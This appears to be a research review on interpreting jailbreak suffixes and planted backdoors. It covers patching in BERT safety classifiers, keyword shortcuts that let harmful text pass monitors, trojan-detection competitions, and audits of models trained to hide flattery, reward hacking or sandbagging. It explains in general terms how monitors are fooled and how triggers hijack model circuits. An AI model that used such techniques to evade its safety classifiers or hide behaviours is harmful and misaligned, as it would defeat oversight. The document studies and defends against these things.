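Even a small classifier has too many neurons to patch one by one. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, so a 20-token suffix has more than 700,000 activations to copy, each requiring its own run. The workshop study used ordinary activation patching together with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these copies at once. Like the estimates in ASGuard and LOCA, attribution patching multiplies the difference in an activation between the two runs by a gradient, in this case that of the score in the recipient run. It needs only one forward pass on each input and one backward pass in total.

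Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly with each activation, so its estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron raises the "safe" score by the amount of its activation, but never by more than 1. Its activation is 0 in the plain run and 4 in the attacked run. Copying the plain value into the attacked run lowers the score by 1, but the estimated effect is 0 because small changes around an activation of 4 don't affect the score. Copying the attacked value into the plain run raises the score by 1, but the estimate is 4. Researchers therefore generally use attribution patching to choose a shortlist of activations, then patch those directly.

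### The route through a BERT classifier

In all four classifiers, the attack's effect first formed in early-layer MLP activations at the suffix tokens, then spread to other positions through those tokens' attention keys. A key is a vector that an attention head compares with a query from another position to determine how much weight that position gives the token. A separate vector, the value, supplies the content that the head passes on.

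BERT has no causal mask, so each token can attend to text on both sides. A suffix can therefore change the activations at the harmful words before it, from the first layer onwards, and patching at those words can reveal the change. In a chat model, the causal mask prevents a suffix from changing the activations at the request tokens before it, so patching there has no effect.

The architecture still determines part of the route. If two texts differ only in their suffix tokens, the activations must first differ at those tokens, and only attention can carry the difference to other positions. BERT classifiers usually classify a text using a special token at its start, so an effective suffix has to influence that position. The roles of the early MLPs and the keys are the informative results, because attention could have used the suffix tokens without any MLP processing, or the effect could have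 travelled mainly through the values.

The workshop study contrasts its findings with earlier attention-based explanations. The findings and those explanations may be compatible, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes dominate attention in chat models but did not investigate the MLPs. Neurons active at the suffix could give its tokens their unusual keys, though this would need testing in a chat model.

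### From neurons to readable text

The searches converged on a few neurons, which makes it less likely that the attacks exploit many unrelated quirks. But the searches share an objective and a method, so they could all have found the same quirk because it is easy to reach by following the gradient.

Suffixes from different source models also share internal features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the SAE features most active on each suffix using Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each list had 20 features, two suffixes would share about 11, while a suffix and random text would share about three. Random text is a weak control because GCG strings tend to contain similar scraps of code and punctuation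 whether or not they work. Failed suffixes would be a better comparison.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how GCG suffixes change the activations of chat models just before the reply. The suffixes moved the activations towards features with readable labels, such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is a plausible response to an unreadable string. These labels describe what changed during the attack, but they might not predict how the model responds to other inputs.

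The readable examples in the workshop study test such a prediction by changing the input. The researchers wrote new text that should exploit what the neurons respond to, rather than intervening on the neurons while the classifier read other text. If the neurons had responded only to particular jumbles of tokens, interpreting them would have been little help in writing sentences. The examples also worked on NemoGuard, a group of Nvidia safety monitors about ten times the size of the BERT classifiers, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

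The study's abstract reports no success rate for these examples and no comparison with other readable additions. Someone might also write text that makes a harmful message look safe without ever examining a neuron. A useful control would be text based on the interpretations of randomly chosen neurons. If the monitors misclassified harmful messages just as often with that text, the suffix analysis would have contributed little.

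### Keyword bias on ordinary prompts

The readable examples were still attacks, so they don't show that the same weaknesses cause errors in normal use. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, provide evidence closer to normal use. They tested two safety classifiers, the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard and an 8-billion-parameter NemoGuard, for reliance on individual words. To find words associated with each label in the training data, they calculated local mutual information (LMI):

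LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log(p(label | word) / p(label))

A word scores highly if it is common and makes the label more likely. If half of all prompts are safe, a word with p(word, safe) = 0.08 scores 0.08 × log(1.6), or about 0.038, when 80% of the prompts containing it are safe. A rare word that appears only in safe prompts, with p(word, safe) = 0.001, scores only about 0.0007. In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands, so words unrelated to harm can become associated with a label.

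When Tasawong and colleagues added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard wrongly accepted up to 135 of them and WildGuard up to 20. The classifiers' detection rates on the same benchmark imply that, without the added words, NemoGuard would have accepted about 40 and WildGuard about 5. NemoGuard's failure rate therefore rose from about 6% to up to 20% without any gradient search. Both classifiers also rejected meaningless lists of harmful-associated words more often than lists of random words.

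These tests use artificial text too, so the researchers also checked WildGuard's results on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of words in safe prompts that were associated with each label, followed by WildGuard's precision, the percentage of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Prompts | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0 | 16.5 | – |
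| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 98.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 27.6 | 92.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 58.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 57.4 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 39.9 |

Tasawong and colleagues attribute the high precision on XSTest to how closely its safe prompts resemble the training data. The rest of the table supports this explanation only loosely. WildGuardTest and OR-Bench contain similar proportions of these words, yet precision differs by more than 50 points. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains. Keywords predict missed harm even less well. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, although those prompts contain far more safe-associated than harmful-associated words.

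The researchers got better evidence from an intervention in which they shuffled the words of each prompt, ran WildGuard on the result and subtracted a share of that score from the original one. The shuffled score is only a rough estimate of what the keywords contribute by themselves, because a shuffled prompt still reveals much of its topic. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harmful prompts raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for those associated with safe prompts raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. Reliance on keywords therefore seems to contribute to both correct and incorrect decisions on ordinary prompts.

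Defences against prompt attacks make similar mistakes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that they reject harmless text because it comes late in a prompt or contains words common in attack data. An optimized suffix could plausibly help an auditor find such a shortcut. But Tasawong and colleagues did not examine neurons, so nobody knows whether the neurons found with GCG cause keyword bias.

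### Real features or flaws

The question of whether attacks exploit real features or mere flaws comes from image recognition, where a tiny change to an image can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many such changes exploit patterns that do predict the correct label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A useful but non-robust feature helps with ordinary images and fails under attack. They tested the idea as follows:

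1. They changed an image slightly, for example one of a dog, until a standard classifier labelled it a cat.
2. They gave the altered image the label "cat" and built a whole training set in this way, which to a person looks entirely mislabelled.
3. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new classifier performed well. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, training on them would not have helped the second network recognize real cats. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other adversarial examples may have different causes, and cite examples another researcher constructed that do not use such features.

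Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to language models in *Unleashing the Unseen* (originally titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*). They found that some jailbreak suffixes also give replies to harmless requests a recognizable style.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in their title, *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used a gradient-based search to turn readable passages into jumbled strings that two models could translate back. Five other models then answered questions about the passages, which described invented entities so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Average accuracy was 98% with the original text, 80% with the optimized strings and 54% with shuffled words mixed with special characters. On simple maths problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search evidently preserved meaning that other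 models could use.

However, Duan and colleagues designed their search to preserve meaning, whereas GCG only has to change the model's output. Their strings also kept many of the original words, and performance dropped considerably when the researchers excluded those words. The experiments show that models can understand some unreadable text, but not whether a jailbreak suffix works by conveying a meaning.

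Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an explanation between the two positions. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features' directions overlap. When a later part of the network reads one feature, it also picks up some of the others:

reading = the feature's own activation + sum of (another feature's activation × its overlap)

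Suppose ten unrelated features each overlap with a "safe" feature by 0.3. A normal text that activates one of them at strength 1 adds 0.3 to the "safe" feature's reading, while a string that activates all ten at that strength adds 3. The model learned each feature, but the attack depends on a combination that may never occur naturally.

In small artificial networks, attacks matched the changes this theory predicts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.92. The transfer rate between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested artificial tasks and image classifiers, so it is uncertain how well the account fits text. They also present superposition as one of several possible causes. If they are right, transfer between models does not prove that an attack exploits a weakness relevant to ordinary inputs. The readability of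 the workshop study's examples is better evidence, since readable text is less likely to need a combination of features that never occurs naturally.

### Real features that do not explain the failure

A classifier can learn a real, readable feature that does not cause the failure an auditor wants to explain. Suppose a classifier flags a text when the evidence of harm minus the evidence of safety is above 2. A harmful text with an optimized suffix scores 4 − 5 = −1, and a harmful message in unfamiliar slang scores 1 − 0 = 1, so the classifier misses both. Suppressing the neurons that supply the evidence of safety raises the first score to 4 but leaves the second at 1. The suffix revealed a real shortcut, but that shortcut does not explain why the classifier missed the slang message, which it did because it failed to recognize the harm.

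*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows how separable a shortcut can be from the normal performance of a classifier that judges replies. WildGuard's training data included 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. When a refusal sentence was inserted into replies that remained harmful, at least one of the three sentences tested changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless for 37.7% of the replies, compared with 0.7% for three unrelated sentences. Two Nvidia classifiers trained on more varied safe replies were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the unrelated sentences, which is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data.

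Feng and colleagues then permanently switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the attention heads and neurons in each of seven classifiers. On WildGuardTest, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 75.3% to 75.0% on unmodified replies, so the classifiers could perform about as well without the shortcut they had learned.

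The components may still have contributed to some ordinary errors. Average recall on the same unmodified replies rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, but F1 barely changed, so much of this gain probably came from flagging more replies overall, including safe ones. On a second benchmark, recall rose from 75.6% to 82.3% and F1 rose by 2.5 points, so the components may have caused some of the missed detections there.

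To test whether the GCG neurons transfer, researchers could take harmful messages that a classifier misses in normal use and patch those neurons with activations from similar messages that it catches. There are many such misses to test on. NemoGuard, for example, missed about 30% of the harmful user messages in ToxicChat.

A positive result would explain errors in the monitor, which may be exactly what its auditor needs. It would explain much less about a chat model's dispositions, because a chat model can represent a request as harmful and comply anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found this for most of the plain harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted. Neurons that lead a classifier to label harmful text as safe would not explain that kind of failure.

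## Models with planted behaviours as a known-answer test

When a chat model accepts a harmful request, nobody knows the true cause in advance, so a researcher can't check whether an optimized suffix helped find it. Researchers can make part of the answer known by training a model to produce a chosen output whenever a particular string, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Security researchers call this a backdoor or trojan. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can then search for a string that produces the same output, and the researchers can compare that string with the trigger.

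### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a NeurIPS competition, set this task for language models. According to the organizers' CodaLab page, the model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs. Participants received all the target outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80, they had to submit 20 candidate triggers. The planted triggers were innocent-looking sentences, and the targets were malicious strings such as computer commands.

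Two scores measured success, as Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. Both use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1:

recall = average, over the planted triggers, of the BLEU score of the closest submitted string

elicitation = average BLEU score between the output a submitted string produces and the target

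Suppose a target has two planted triggers, and the closest submitted strings score 0.3 and 0.1 against them. Recall is the average of these scores, 0.2, even if every submitted string produces the target perfectly, which makes elicitation 1.

The winning team, which used an improved version of GCG, scored 0.987 for elicitation but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 for recall through chance overlap. Standard GCG had scored 0.068 for elicitation and 0.109 for recall, so the improved version was much better at producing the outputs but only slightly better at recovering the triggers.

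The search objective explains much of this gap. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) started a search at the planted triggers themselves. In the smaller of the two final models, the search stayed at only about a third of them. From the rest, it moved to other strings that made the target output more likely. A search that maximizes the likelihood of the target output therefore won't necessarily stop at the planted trigger.

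Low recall doesn't prove that the strings used a different mechanism, because BLEU compares only text, and two strings with no words in common could still activate the same components. Straznickas and colleagues found a hint of shared structure. When they searched for a trigger for one target, they often succeeded much faster by starting from a trigger planted for an unrelated target than from random text. They suggest that training may have connected the trojans internally, but they didn't examine the activations.

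The strings may equally have worked without anything the trojan training created. Rakotonirina and colleagues used a similar search to make Pythia-6.9B, from the model family used in the challenge, produce chosen continuations without any planted trigger. Participants had the original model's weights, so to check this they could have run each successful string on that model. A string that also produced the target there would not depend on the trojan.

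Newer methods can recover some planted triggers. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the CSO method recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while a comparison method recovered it in 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also reports that CSO recovered triggers best in its tests. But these triggers were only one to three tokens long, far shorter than the sentences in the 2023 challenge. The method in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) still needed a separate verification stage to tell real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

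### Backdoors that switch off refusal

A 2024 competition, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), resembled jailbreaking more closely. The organizers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger string, different for each copy, followed the request. Participants looked for strings that made the replies as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

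| Model | No string | Random strings | Planted trigger | Winning team's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −6.7 |

The scores for random strings come from a different set of questions, so small differences between that column and the others mean little.

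The second-placed team recovered model 4's trigger exactly and all but the last character of model 5's. It mainly compared the models' token vectors, because training had changed the vectors of the trigger's tokens more than most. For model 5, the team also guessed missing pieces of English words after the organizers hinted that some triggers were readable. Both recoveries relied more on evidence in the weights than on a search for harmful output.

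The winning team found its string for model 4 with a gradient-guided search. The string shared no token with the planted trigger, yet it produced more harmful replies. It might have activated the planted mechanism more strongly than the trigger did, or it might have been an ordinary jailbreak that bypassed the mechanism. Random strings alone lowered model 4's score considerably, so its refusals were already fragile when any odd text followed the request.

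A simple check is to test the string on the other four models, which share the same base model and similar training but have different triggers. If the string jailbroke all five equally well, it would probably not depend on the mechanism planted in model 4. The competition scored each string only on the model the team submitted it for.

A string can also differ from the trigger and still use the planted mechanism. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words the attackers had not planted also elicited harmful replies from backdoored models. Training had apparently taught the models to respond to more than the exact trigger.

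### Audits without a known target

Participants in both competitions knew what to look for. An auditor often doesn't, and a method like GCG needs a specified output to maximize. This may help explain why optimized prompts are little used in audits of models with implanted habits or objectives.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour.

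With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the audited model had to continue raw text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it had to continue a reply whose opening words the tool had supplied. Tools that examined or changed activations helped with some models but did worse overall than these prompting tools. One, which steered the models towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it made them report faults they didn't have.

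None of the 13 tool configurations used gradient-optimized prompts, so the benchmark doesn't show whether such prompts would have helped. A GCG suffix is optimized to make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening. Supplying that opening directly requires no search, so an auditor who only wants to see the behaviour may not need a suffix.

Sheshadri and colleagues also summarize Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its replies were scored. In a separate exercise, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

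Auditors can also find clues to a trigger without producing the behaviour, the reverse of what happened in the 2023 challenge. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The paper's method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them triggered the behaviour. These phrases would help an auditor guess the condition, while an optimized string that triggers the behaviour might give no clue to it.

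### Following a planted trigger through the network

Knowing the trigger doesn't reveal which components carry out the behaviour. Researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, used patching to find them in Gaperon, a family of language models with harmless planted triggers. A phrase of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

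Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patched attention heads between prompts with the real trigger and prompts with invented Latin phrases of the same token length. They then repeated the patching without a trigger, comparing prompts in French or German with the same prompts in English. For each comparison, they listed the ten heads with the largest effects.

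The lists for the trigger and for natural text had three to six heads in common, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the models already use for language. The causal evidence is stronger for German because, in the two larger models, disabling the shared heads clearly affected the prediction of German text but not of French. A possible explanation is that the models had been trained on so much French that it had become a default.

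Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers in an unusual form. In roughly layers 17 to 26, a classifier trained to recognize French in the activations treats the prompt as English.
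3. The MLP in the last layer converts the signal into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Corrupting the last position at any layer almost completely stopped the switch. This result is guaranteed at the final layer but more informative at earlier layers, because later attention heads could have attended to the trigger again and restored the signal, but did not.

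The comparison input affected part of this map. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the two replacements gave results within about three percentage points of each other.

The model still switched to French at least 96% of the time when the trigger's three words were reordered in any way except complete reversal, but only 12% of prompts favoured French when its nine tokens were scrambled. An optimized string might therefore use the early stage without reproducing the trigger exactly, if it contained the right word-like pieces.

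### Entering the route at a later point

A string could also skip the early stage and produce the signal that normally follows it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, showed that an intervention can do this in Gaperon. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. Activating one feature in the residual stream at layer 15 made the model continue up to 95% of untriggered English prompts in French.

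Many other features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on the output. Removing features found in attention or MLP outputs rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. So even if an optimized string activates the same features as the trigger, the two strings may not work through them. The results also depended on the type of autoencoder. With another type, the best feature at layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly, but steering produced French only 2% of the time.

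Image classifiers provide some evidence that adversarial searches find planted mechanisms. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to assign a chosen label to any image with a trigger. They then altered other images to cause any misclassification, without targeting that label. More than 40% of the altered images still received it, whereas mistakes in clean classifiers were spread evenly over the wrong labels. The altered images also produced internal features similar to those produced by images with the trigger.

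The labels show that the planted behaviour strongly influenced the search. The similar features are weaker evidence, since they may only reflect the shared label. Mu and colleagues compared features but didn't patch activations between the two kinds of image.

### Patching both runs in one model

No published study appears to have used activation patching on both a run with a planted trigger and a run with an optimized string in the same language model. Behavioural scores cannot replace this experiment. If the trigger and the optimized string both make a model switch to French on 98% of prompts, they may share the whole internal pathway, only its later part, or nothing before the output.

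The experiment would use one planted model and the same plain request throughout:

1. Add three strings of equal length to the request in separate runs: the planted trigger, an optimized string from a search that didn't use the trigger, and a control suffix that leaves the model's behaviour normal.
2. Patch in both directions between the trigger run and the control run to map the components behind the planted behaviour.
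3. Make the same map for the optimized string, using the same control.
4. Carry out a transfer test in each direction. In the optimized-string run, reset the components from the trigger's map to their values in the control run. In the trigger run, do the same with the components from the optimized string's map.

Each possible route predicts a different pattern of results:

| Route of the optimized string | Reset the trigger's early components in the optimized-string run | Reset the trigger's middle-layer signal in the optimized-string run | Reset the optimized string's early components in the trigger run |
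|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the trigger's from the start | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
| Joins the trigger's route later | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops | Behaviour continues |
| Separate until the output | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues |

The patch for the middle column should be narrow. In Gaperon, the trigger's signal travels through the last position, and an optimized string's signal would probably pass through there too, even if it took a different route to get there. Overwriting the whole vector at that position would then stop both. Resetting only the features that Antoun and colleagues found to control the switch would be a better test. The last MLP is unsuitable for patching because it also produces French when the prompt is ordinary French text.

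If an optimized string could produce the behaviour through two routes, either of which was enough, it would wrongly seem to use a different route from the trigger. To detect this, researchers could copy the signal from the optimized-string run into the control run and test whether it produces the behaviour on its own. They should also reset randomly chosen components for comparison, and use strings from many independent searches, since one string may be unusual.

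Gaperon would be a convenient first model because its French trigger has already been mapped in detail and its output is harmless. The five models from the 2024 competition are more relevant to jailbreaks because their planted behaviour is complying with harmful requests.

### A planted behaviour that needs no strange string

Even a perfect match would have limited value for an auditor interested in a model's dispositions. A planted trigger is itself a rare string, so the match would show that patching with one unusual input can locate the mechanism built for another. It wouldn't show that patching with an optimized suffix can locate the cause of a failure on ordinary inputs.

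One of the behaviours in AuditBench would make a better test. Models with this behaviour give only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behave normally with everyone else. The trigger is a readable fact about the user. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models by having the audited model write the user's messages.

In a model trained to favour Anthropic researchers, investigators could patch between two requests for feedback that differ only in the user's employer, and map the components responsible for the favouritism. They could then search for a suffix that makes the model equally uncritical of a researcher from another company, and use patching to find the components behind the suffix's effect. If resetting those components restored criticism for the Anthropic researcher, without making the model harsher towards everyone, they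 would have used the suffix to locate part of the planted disposition.

The method might still succeed more easily on planted behaviours than on faults nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas real problems may arise more diffusely during training.
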